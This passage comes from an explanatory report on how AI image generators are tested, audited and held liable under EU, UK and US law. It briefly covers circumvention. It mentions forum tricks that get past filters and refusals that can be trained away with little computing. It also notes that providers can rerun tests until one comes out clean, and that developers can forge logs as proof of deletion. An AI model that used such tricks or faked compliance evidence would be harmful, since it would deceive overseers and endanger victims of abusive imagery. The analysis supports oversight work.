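| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
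| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. Even so, 3,000 attempts without a prohibited picture are good evidence of a reduction. If the old version fulfilled 60% of the same requests, the service has gone from producing about 600 prohibited pictures a day to probably no more than one. Whether one a day counts as reliable prevention is a legal question.

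The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers who write 300 requests and send each one ten times have made 3,000 attempts, but if a given request nearly always gets the same result, they learn little more than they would from 300 attempts, and the bound is closer to 1%. Dividing the test among languages also raises the bound for each language. If 3,000 attempts are spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages, each language gets 125, and its bound is about 2.4%.

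The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose that all 3,000 were plainly worded, while a fifth of real attempts use a trick from a forum that works 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts a day, 200 use the trick and 10 of those succeed, ten times as many as the bound suggests. Testing more plainly worded requests wouldn't reveal the problem. Abusers share whatever works, so the proportion using the trick will probably grow. A test that left out foreseeable tricks would therefore be weak evidence under Recital 12.

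A provider can also get a clean result by repeating a test until it passes. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 attempts has a 5% chance of finding no failures. A provider that runs the test 14 times with new requests each time has a better than even chance of at least one clean result, and could show the authority only that one. The provider should therefore record every run, including those that find failures. It should also keep some test requests from the engineers who train the filter, because a filter trained on those requests would do better on them than on new ones.

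### Testing for material that is illegal to make

No volunteer can consent to a test for child sexual abuse material. In the UK, creating or possessing such images is a crime even if AI-generated, so a tester could commit an offence by finding a weakness. The UK government has said that, without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

The EU ban allows such tests where national law provides a defence. But Recital 13 doesn't create a defence in a country whose criminal law has none, and Recital 15 still lets prosecutors bring charges under other laws. For a company with testers in two member states, the same test may be lawful in one and a crime in the other.

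The UK has chosen to authorise particular testers. In the letter *Crime and Policing Bill*, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) announced amendments on testing for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate as testers AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports abuse images. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a promise of strict conditions and possible new criminal offences for testers who breach them. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned an expert group to prevent leaks and support the researchers, who may find the work distressing.

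The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April, but this did not authorise anyone to start testing. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that only some provisions came into force on 29 June. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet from May, describes the testing defence as a power for a minister to permit testing. Ministers must use that power through regulations approved by Parliament. The factsheet names no authorised tester, so a developer has to check whether any regulations in force cover it before running such a test.

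The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted for child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. As of August 2026, the official text still marked this offence as not in force. The defences to it cover preventing or investigating crime, the security services and Ofcom, but none mentions AI developers.

A provider without authorisation can still test the input filter by sending it written requests with the image model disconnected, so that the system never makes a picture. If the filter lets 2% of them through, the whole system's failure rate on those requests can't be higher than 2%, because the later safeguards can only stop more. But this test doesn't show how many of that 2% the later safeguards would catch.

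### Why is deletion harder to check than a change in outputs?

A tester can check whether a system still produces a forbidden picture by asking for one. It is harder to check whether the weights still show the influence of a deleted photograph, because the tester needs to know how the model would behave if the developer had never used the photograph. For a large model, nobody can find that out exactly without paying for a second training run.

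Researchers often use a less demanding test called membership inference. The tester gives the model an example and tries to judge from its response whether the example was in the training data. Unusual confidence, for instance, suggests that it was. If the tester can no longer tell, the unlearning method passes. But Brimhall and colleagues point out that some unlearning methods are designed to do well on this test, so passing it is weaker evidence that those methods work.

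Their own comparison of retrained and unlearned image classifiers, mentioned earlier, is a stricter test. An examiner has to say whether a model was retrained or unlearned, using the original model, the training data and the list of deleted examples. If the examiner can do no better than guessing, the deletion has succeeded. None of the four methods they tried passed.

The developer's own records may not prove compliance either. Brimhall and colleagues describe earlier research on forged proofs of deletion. By choosing the order of the remaining data during training, a dishonest developer can produce the same weights as a model trained on the deleted data. It could then present a training log that doesn't include that data. An auditor who supervised the retraining would presumably be harder to fool than one who received the log afterwards.

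### What would a regulator's audits achieve?

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how often a regulator should inspect a company that has promised to unlearn people's data. In the model, thorough unlearning makes the company's product worse, so the company has an incentive to unlearn less thoroughly. The regulator pays for each inspection and collects a fine if it finds a violation.

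The company chooses a number ε, which limits how different the treated model may be from one retrained without the data. Leaving aside a tiny allowance for failure, no outcome may be more than *e*^ε times as likely with one as with the other. At ε = 0 the two are indistinguishable, and at ε = 0.1 the limit is about 11%. If the regulator makes *m* inspections and a single failed one counts as a violation, the chance of catching the company is

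1 − *e*^(−*m*ε)

A company that deletes fairly thoroughly (ε = 0.5) has an 86% chance of failing if the regulator inspects it four times. A careless company (ε = 2) has the same chance of failing after one inspection.

The paper's main result is that when fines are high and there are many deletion requests, the regulator can do best by inspecting less often. As requests increase, unlearning does more damage to the product, so the company does it less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. In a simulation with a fine 30 times the cost of an inspection, inspecting less often became best once people had asked for more than 3.7% of the training data to be deleted. With low fines, the regulator should inspect more as requests increase.

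Lin and colleagues also find that the regulator always does better by announcing in advance how many inspections it will make. But "better" here includes money from fines and savings on inspections. If the regulator cares enough about money compared with deletion, it announces fewer inspections and the company deletes less thoroughly, which is worse for the people who wanted their data removed.

The model relies on assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice. The regulator must know how much data the company was asked to delete and how strongly unlearning affects the product, and must have the most powerful test the theory allows. Its inspections must also be independent of one another, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several tests of the same AI model may make the same mistakes. They calibrated their model with a program for recognising handwritten digits that has 7,850 weights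 and was trained on 1,000 pictures. The theory behind their formula also assumes a simple mathematical relationship between the weights and the errors, which a chatbot does not have.

The formula also has no threshold for compliance. In the simulations, a company caught violating the rules has to bring ε down to 0.1. But a company already at 0.1 would still have a 63% chance of failing at least one of ten inspections. A real regulator would need a rule that lets a company pass if it has done what the law requires.

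The paper compares its predictions with the EU, where some countries have increased audits, and China, which has reduced the required frequency. Lin and colleagues call their model only one plausible explanation for the difference, and comparing two jurisdictions that differ in so many other ways can't really test it. The model is more useful for showing that fines, inspection costs and the test's accuracy have to be considered together.

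### Monitoring the system after release

Tests before release can't cover tricks that nobody has invented yet, so the provider also needs a way to learn about misuse it has to correct.

Each report shows a real failure, but a lack of reports proves little. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for depending on victims to find the pictures and report them. Many victims never see the pictures, and those who do may not know which system made them. If one victim in 50 reports a picture to the right provider, three reports could mean 150 pictures. Some complaints will also go elsewhere, because people can use the European Commission's online complaint tool for systems that its AI Office supervises, complain to national authorities or go to court.

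The provider can look for failures itself by checking what its filters let through, but a random sample is inefficient when failures are rare. If 10 prohibited requests get through among 10 million a day, reviewing 10,000 a day at random will find about one every 100 days. If reviewers instead check the 10,000 requests that came closest to being blocked, and half of the missed requests are among them, they will find five a day. They still need a small random sample, because the filter may not come close to blocking a well-disguised request. Recital 12 requires such monitoring to comply with privacy and data protection law, so the provider can't keep every picture and let any employee look through them.

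When monitoring reveals a new trick, the provider can add it to the tests and run them again. It should also rerun the tests whenever it changes the weights, the instructions or a filter, since changing one can affect how well the others work.

These results are useful only if the provider knows which version they belong to. Suppose someone complains in March about a picture made on 5 January. The provider has to establish which weights, system prompt, filter settings and country policy applied to that request. The model's name isn't enough, because the filters may have changed while the weights stayed the same. During a gradual release, two users in the same city may have received different versions on the same day.

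Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't list the records a provider must keep to show that it complies with the ban, and the detailed technical documentation rules in Article 11 apply to high-risk systems. A sensible record would contain the exact version of each part, the dates and countries in which it was used, the test requests, every result and the reasons for any change. With these, an outsider could repeat the test or at least check the calculations.

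Keeping the old version for comparison can be unlawful. If a court orders a company to destroy a model or stop storing a song in the model's weights, the company can't keep a copy to prove that the new model is different. It would have to finish the comparison before the court's deadline or ask the court for permission to keep a copy. Afterwards it could keep the test results and a digital fingerprint of the deleted file, which identifies the file but can't be used to rebuild it.

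## Who is liable for a model that the law has overtaken?

An authority can fine a provider for breaking a rule, and a person harmed by the provider's system can sue for compensation. In both cases, the result depends on when the harm happened, when the system came onto the market and who has changed it since. For example, a photo editor released in 2025 might have been lawful then but lack the safeguards that providers have needed since the EU's ban on intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026.

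### Before the rule applies

A picture that the editor produced in November 2026 can't break a ban that began in December, but the provider may still be liable under older laws. Recital 16 of the 2026 amendment preserves national remedies for violations of people's image, privacy and dignity. Data protection law and criminal law also applied all along.

Court rulings usually come without a grace period. The Munich court interpreted existing copyright law when it ruled on song lyrics, so OpenAI was liable for what it had done before the judgment. A provider can therefore break the law for years before a court makes that clear.

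### During the grace period

A grace period postpones only the duty it covers. Until 2 December, no authority could fine the photo editor's provider under the new ban, but a woman whose picture a user had altered could still go to court under national law. Complaints that the provider received in October may also count against it later, because they made similar misuse in December easier to foresee.

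Article 111 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council revised in 2026, sets out most of the transition rules for older systems. It distinguishes high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many tasks.

| Type of system or model | Counts as "older" if released before | Deadline for older ones |
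|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | None, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | None, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
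| Generators whose outputs need marks | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Systems under the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No special rule | 2 December 2026 |

Providers of older general-purpose models get two years to comply, but providers of many older high-risk systems may never have to. Under Recital 39, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to new customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

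### Does the ban reach systems released earlier?

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids providers from placing on the market or putting into service a system that lacks adequate safeguards. "Placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time. The photo editor's provider could argue that it placed the editor on the market in 2025, before the ban existed, and that Article 5 doesn't mention keeping a product available.

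There are several good replies. The legislators gave older systems extra time to add marks but made no such allowance for the ban, and Article 111's exemption for older high-risk systems expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected. Recital 39 implies that a company places each unit on the market separately, so each new sale might count as a new placing. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for its first use, which arguably happens whenever a new business customer signs up. The safeguards must also correct reported misuse, which providers can do only after release. In its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's original prohibitions, the Commission said that these apply in principle to all systems, regardless of when they came onto the market.

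The provider's argument is therefore weak for a hosted service that keeps accepting new users. It is stronger for weights that a developer uploaded in 2025 and hasn't changed since. No court has decided either case. Deployers can't rely on the release date at all, because the ban on use applies to what they do after 2 December, however old the system is.

The AI Office supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems inside very large online platforms. If a company disobeys an order to correct one of these systems, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €365 million a year, that is up to €50,000 a day.

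### Can an update made to comply create new duties?

Updating an older high-risk system to obey one law can trigger new obligations under the EU AI Act. Suppose that in 2029 a company retrains its older hiring tool because a court has found that the company used some applicants' data unlawfully. If the retraining significantly changes the tool's design, the tool has to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a formal assessment before the company can supply it. Article 111 makes no exception for changes made to obey another law. Companies therefore have a reason to choose the smallest fix that works, or to leave an old system alone.

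The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more lenient towards updates. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, however often the provider trains it further. A model released in May 2025 therefore keeps its deadline of August 2027 even if the provider later teaches it new refusals. Retraining from scratch is a more thorough fix, but it creates a new model because it involves a new pre-training run. The provider then has to meet all the duties for general-purpose models as soon as it releases the replacement.

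The Commission doesn't expect providers of these older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data if that isn't possible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. A developer that kept no record of which websites it copied in 2022 might be exempt, but it would have to disclose and justify the gap in its copyright policy and in its public summary of the training data.

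This leniency would not have helped OpenAI in Munich, because the guidelines cover only the AI Act, not copyright or liability law. They also don't bind the Court of Justice.

### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

Many companies adapt models that somebody else developed. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this happens when

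computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used for the original model

For the earlier example, a model that took 10²⁵ operations and $14 million to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or $4.7 million. The further training that taught the model to refuse a new kind of request took 10²¹ operations, about 1/3,300 of the threshold. If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing training the original model took, it uses a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most advanced models, and 3.3 × 10²² for any other model.

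The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A company whose modification reaches it usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computing, normally far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. Because the ban on intimate images applies to *systems*, a company that builds an app on the modified model can't avoid the ban by staying below the threshold.

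### Who has to compensate an injured person?

The AI Act doesn't give victims compensation, but they can seek it under national law, including the laws that implement the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive replaces rules from 1985 that left unclear whether software was a product.

The new rules cover products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. The directive originally applied to products that came onto the market "after 9 December", so neither set of rules covered a product released on that day. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

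Under Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares this with the liability kettle makers already have.

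The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A woman who develops depression after someone circulates a fake nude picture of her could therefore make a claim, but the violation of her privacy would not be enough by itself. She could still seek compensation for the privacy violation under data protection law or national law.

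Chatbot providers could also object that Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider could cite this case. An injured user would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the advice, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish software from information.

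### What if the provider didn't supply an update?

A kettle maker is not normally liable for a defect that appears after the kettle has left the factory. Software is different because its manufacturer can often keep changing it. Under Article 4 of the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, if a defect is caused by the manufacturer's software, a faulty update or the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety", the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release.

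A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer still controls the product after release, a court also considers that later period. So a hosted photo editor that met every rule at release could arguably become defective if the law later requires better safeguards. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a provider can fix a system without admitting that it was unsafe before.

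Recital 51 weakens the injured person's case. It says that the directive imposes no duty to supply updates, and it mostly discusses security flaws, so a provider could argue that a safeguard against intimate images is not the kind of update the legislators had in mind. The provider also isn't liable if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

The provider has other defences:

| Defence | Would it help the photo editor's provider? |
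|---|---|
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available | Hardly, if users were already sharing the trick in a forum. The provider's own ignorance doesn't count |
| The product was defective because it complied with the law | Only if the law itself required the dangerous feature, and not if the provider merely chose a bad way of complying |
| The injured person was negligent | Not against someone who never used the editor |
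| Another person misused the product | No, this does not reduce what the provider owes her |
| The terms of service exclude liability | No, they have no effect on her claim |

Member states can also withdraw the defence based on undiscoverable defects, within limits.

Providers will need good records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Lawyers for victims will probably argue that the ban on intimate images is such a rule. A provider can rebut the presumption in either case, for example with the test results and version records described earlier.

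### Have the member states adopted the new rules?

Member states have until 9 December to turn the directive into national law. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had passed the law that week. The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

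Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky writes that consultation on the Austrian draft ended on 12 November and that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Until then, Austrian courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and victims may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Suing over the same defective app could therefore be easier in Germany than in Austria during this period.

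### After a fix that fails

If the photo editor's provider adds a filter in December and users find a way round it in February, the provider has not automatically broken the ban. But once it knows about the workaround, it has to correct the misuse.

If the AI Office investigates, it can make the provider's commitments legally binding, such as a promise to retrain the filter by a certain date. If the provider misses that date, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, even if its original mistake was excusable. The AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement, and if the infringement is continuing, the five years begin only when it ends.

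A fix can also cause harm. If a new filter mistakes a user's holiday photographs for prohibited pictures and deletes them, the manufacturer may have to pay for the lost data. There may be nothing to compensate if the user can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost.

A large enough update can bring an old product under the new directive. When a manufacturer substantially modifies software, Recital 40 treats the result as a new product released on the day of the change, and a ten-year limit on claims starts again. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial under Article 4 only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and creates a new, different or greater danger. A filter that only blocks more prohibited pictures would not meet this test. Recital 39 is broader and mentions any change that affects a product's compliance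 or risk profile. Read literally, that would include most updates that providers make to comply with a new law, but a recital can't override the article.

### How does American law differ?

US federal law on intimate images focuses on the people and platforms that distribute them. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including realistic AI-generated ones, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

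The 48 hours start with the request, so the model's release date doesn't matter. The provider also doesn't have to change the model. If a woman reports a picture at 9 a.m. on Monday, the platform has to remove it by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, but the same model can make a new one on Thursday, which she would also have to report.

The removal duty mainly covers services where users post things for others to see. If somebody posts a picture made by Grok on X, X has to remove it. The duty probably doesn't cover an image editor that shows its results only to the person who requested them, or a developer that only publishes model weights. In the EU, by contrast, the provider of such an editor needs safeguards before anyone complains.

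Compensation for defective products is mostly governed by state law, and state courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge allowed claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in its conversations, which resembles the European distinction between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. When Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok, they also relied on existing law, in their case consumer protection law.

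### Copies that nobody can recall

Liability is easiest to assign when business customers have chosen to keep an old version. The provider still controls that version, so it can hardly blame the customers' choice for the lack of a filter. A customer that has built the old version into its own product may be liable alongside the provider.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't install it on users' computers, so it has a good defence against claims about copies whose owners ignored the correction. A developer that publishes no correction has a weaker defence, since it arguably could still supply one.

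The European Union exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the original developer is not. The exemption clearly protects a university group that publishes its research, but courts will have to decide whether a large company is engaged in a commercial activity when it gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

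Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. They can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company that turns another provider's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider in place of the original. The original provider must still help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed in this way.

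People disagree about how much responsibility the original developer should keep. The developer decides whether to make a release it can never undo, and only the developer can clean the training data before thousands of copies exist. It may also be the only party a victim can identify that has enough money to pay. And if a developer's responsibility ended when it published the weights, it could avoid the cost of filters and monitoring by giving a model away instead of hosting it.

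On the other hand, a developer can't supervise what strangers do with its model five years later. If it had to pay for all the resulting harm, only companies rich enough to bear the risk would publish weights, and perhaps not even they would. A person who trains away a model's refusals acts deliberately, as does a user who generates a fake nude of a colleague. A site that hosts the modified file can delete it once somebody reports it. Any of them could have prevented the harm without taking the model away from everyone else. The European Commission treats the developer who uploaded a general-purpose model as its provider, not the site that hosts it.

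It seems most reasonable to make each party liable for what it could control. The developer would be liable for the model as released, including how easily an ordinary user could switch off its safeguards, and others would be liable for what they did later. EU law comes fairly close to this. But if the developer was non-commercial and whoever modified the model is anonymous, a victim may have nobody to sue. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

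### One picture and three possible defendants

Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image model in March 2026. An app maker trains the model a little further on portraits and launches a photo app in January 2027 without any content filter. In February an office worker uses the app at home to make a nude picture of a colleague and sends it to their friends. The colleague develops depression and loses €9,000 in wages, and a court values her suffering at €6,000.

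| | Under the AI Act | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably no breach, since it released the weights before the ban, and weights alone may not be a system | Probably nothing under the new directive, since the model came out before 9 December 2026 |
| App maker | Breach, as the provider of a system without adequate safeguards | Up to €15,000 if the court regards the missing filter as a defect |
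| User | No breach, as the use was purely personal | Liable under national law, and possibly guilty of a crime |

The app maker did too little training to become the provider of the model, but it is still the provider of the app. If the court accepts the colleague's claim under the directive, she can demand the full €15,000 from the app maker, even though the user chose to make the picture. The app maker can then try to recover some of the money from the user under national law. It may also argue that the picture is information and not a product, but no court has ruled on that argument yet.

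If the developer had published the model commercially in January 2027, the colleague could also sue it as the maker of a defective component, provided she could show that the model itself was defective. If the app maker had launched its app in November 2026, her claim would fall under the 1985 rules, unless a later update had substantially modified the app. If she had been humiliated but not ill, she would have no claim under the directive and would have to rely on privacy law.

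## How do frequent rule changes affect legal certainty?

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires in time to follow it. The app's release date, November or January, determined whether the office worker's colleague could claim under the new liability directive. People can plan around such dates if they know them early enough. Frequent rule changes make it harder to know the requirements in time, especially for a provider that needs months to change its model.

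### What does legal certainty require?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a requirement, and an AI provider could have trouble with any of them.

| Fuller's requirement | How a legislature or authority could breach it |
|---|---|
| General rules | It decides case by case which filters are acceptable and never states a rule |
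| Publication | It applies a pass mark for filters that only its own staff have seen |
| No retroactivity | It fines a provider for pictures made before the ban began |
| Clarity | It requires "good" filters and gives no idea what that means |
| No contradictions | It orders a company both to keep its old weights as evidence and to delete them |
| Possibility of compliance | It orders a developer to correct every downloaded copy of a model |
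| Constancy | It changes the rule every month when the necessary training takes two |
| Enforcement that matches the rules | It promises to overlook minor violations and then fines companies for them |

Fuller didn't expect any legal system to meet all eight principles perfectly, but he thought a system that completely failed any one of them was not a legal system at all. He also saw retroactive laws and constantly changing laws as related problems, because both harm people who made plans based on the existing law.

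How much change is too much depends on how the provider has to comply. Suppose legislators announce each new rule *N* days before it applies, the rule lasts *T* days, and the provider needs *t* days to adapt. The provider is then out of date for this share of the rule's life:

(*t* − *N*) ÷ *T*

A negative result means the provider is ready in time, and a result above 1 means the next rule arrives before the provider has complied with the current one. The table assumes a new rule every 180 days. The EU gave 131 days' notice of its ban on intimate images, counting from the text's publication.

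| Necessary change | Time needed | Out of date with no notice | With 60 days' notice | With 131 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy text for a filter | 3 days | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Further training | 30 days | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| New model from scratch | 270 days | 100% | 100% | 77% |

A provider that only has to edit a policy can keep up with two new rules a year, even at short notice, but one that has to build a new model for each rule would be breaking the law for most of the year.

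### What do the European courts require?

The European courts demand less than Fuller's list might suggest. In a 1979 case brought by the *Sunday Times*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a law must be precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, if necessary with legal advice. It accepted that many laws must be somewhat vague to keep up with changing circumstances.

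The European Court of Human Rights expects professionals to take more care than others in assessing legal risk. In Cantoni v. France (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacy licence argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The products included vitamin C and antiseptics, and French courts had disagreed about whether some of them were medicines. He lost because, with proper advice, he should have known that he was running a real risk of prosecution. An AI company with its own lawyers would probably also lose if it argued that the words "reasonable and adequate" were too vague.

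The EU's Court of Justice also protects legitimate expectations. In 1979 a Dutch farmer named Mulder accepted a payment under a European scheme to stop delivering milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules gave farmers quotas based on their production in 1983, so he got none. In 1988 the Court ruled in his favour because the authorities had encouraged him to stop and then penalised him for it. An AI provider might have a similar claim if the AI Office persuaded it to suspend a tool for repairs and a later law exempted only tools in use during the suspension. Merely hoping that the law of 2025 would last does not give a provider such a claim.

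Sudden changes in the law can be unlawful. Hungary banned slot machines outside casinos in 2012, and existing licences lapsed almost immediately. In Berlington Hungary (2015), the Court of Justice said that businesses can't expect the law to stay the same, but that a legislature that cancels licences early must allow enough time to adapt or pay reasonable compensation. The comparison is imperfect because image generators don't need a licence, but the case suggests that the length of a grace period can matter in court.

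These protections are weakest when the change comes from a judge. The Court of Justice's interpretation of an EU law normally applies from the day the law took effect, and the Court rarely makes exceptions.

### When did providers receive guidance?

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on the intimate-image ban only when the ban began to apply. The regulation itself had been public since July, but for at least the five weeks of the consultation, providers will be working from draft guidelines that may change. They may have to adjust their filters for the draft and again for the final version.

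Guidance on the marking duty came earlier. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) made a draft available to providers on 8 May 2026, 86 days before the duty began. The Commission published the final version on 20 July, 13 days before the duty applied to new systems. A grace period gave providers of older systems 135 days.

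Those details affected what engineers had to build. According to *EU AI Act Update*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the final guidelines exempt computer code, translations and short texts such as captions from marking. A company planning to launch a coding assistant on 3 August therefore had two weeks to confirm it didn't need to mark the code. The law firm expects that many businesses will have to revisit compliance assessments they had already made.

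### What happens when nobody enforces a rule?

Fuller's last requirement is that officials apply the rules they have announced. Belgium, one of the three countries that members of the European Parliament considered unprepared to enforce the ban, illustrates how officials can be unready to do so. The Brussels Times reported that the Belgian telecommunications regulator would probably take the main role, but parliament had not yet approved the law appointing it or set a date for the vote. The minister responsible said dividing the work among several authorities had required more legal preparation.

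A provider can't safely treat weak enforcement as permission, because people can go to court themselves and the AI Office supervises some systems directly. But many operators seem willing to take the risk. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. Weak enforcement is unfair to providers that paid for filters and tests, and it means victims may have to enforce their rights at their own expense.

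### Postponed and rewritten laws

The regulation that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the postponement came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for safety components of products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the deadline mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The law firm Cooley explains that companies would otherwise have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks. That would have been very difficult, but the postponement upset the plans of companies that had prepared on time. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so for eight months companies had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed.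 Job applicants now have to wait 16 months longer for the protections.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it applied. The law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* attributes the halt to the attorney general, who confirmed after a lawsuit that he would not enforce the law that summer.

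According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement on 1 May and the governor signed it within two weeks, on 14 May. It mostly requires companies to tell people when software influences an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct their data or ask for human review. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to apply from 1 January 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

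Companies may not have the final details until then, because the attorney general's deadline for part of the rules is that day. His office published a revised draft on 6 October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general or define those violations.

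A company that prepared early for the 2024 law may have paid for work it no longer needs, while one that waited saved the money. If this happens often enough, companies will reasonably start to treat deadlines as provisional. The people affected also lost something. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the new law for exempting many industries and not letting people sue companies that violate it.

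California's AI Transparency Act requires generative AI providers to mark AI-generated pictures, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The state moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). When the Act took effect, it covered services with more than a million monthly users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

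That threshold lasted 59 days. The state removed it on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). An image generator with 50,000 users could therefore become covered by the Act overnight. This is a much clearer breach of constancy than the EU's postponement, because a small provider had no time to build the tool after the law passed.

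### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Critics of open standards say that providers can't know which safeguards are enough and will block lawful content to be safe. In April, AlgorithmWatch asked legislators in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) to define exactly when an image, video or audio editor falls under the ban, and warned of side effects for open-source AI. It wanted the decision to depend on a system's functions, possible uses, aims and training data. The final text contains a similar list but doesn't specify how well a filter has to work.

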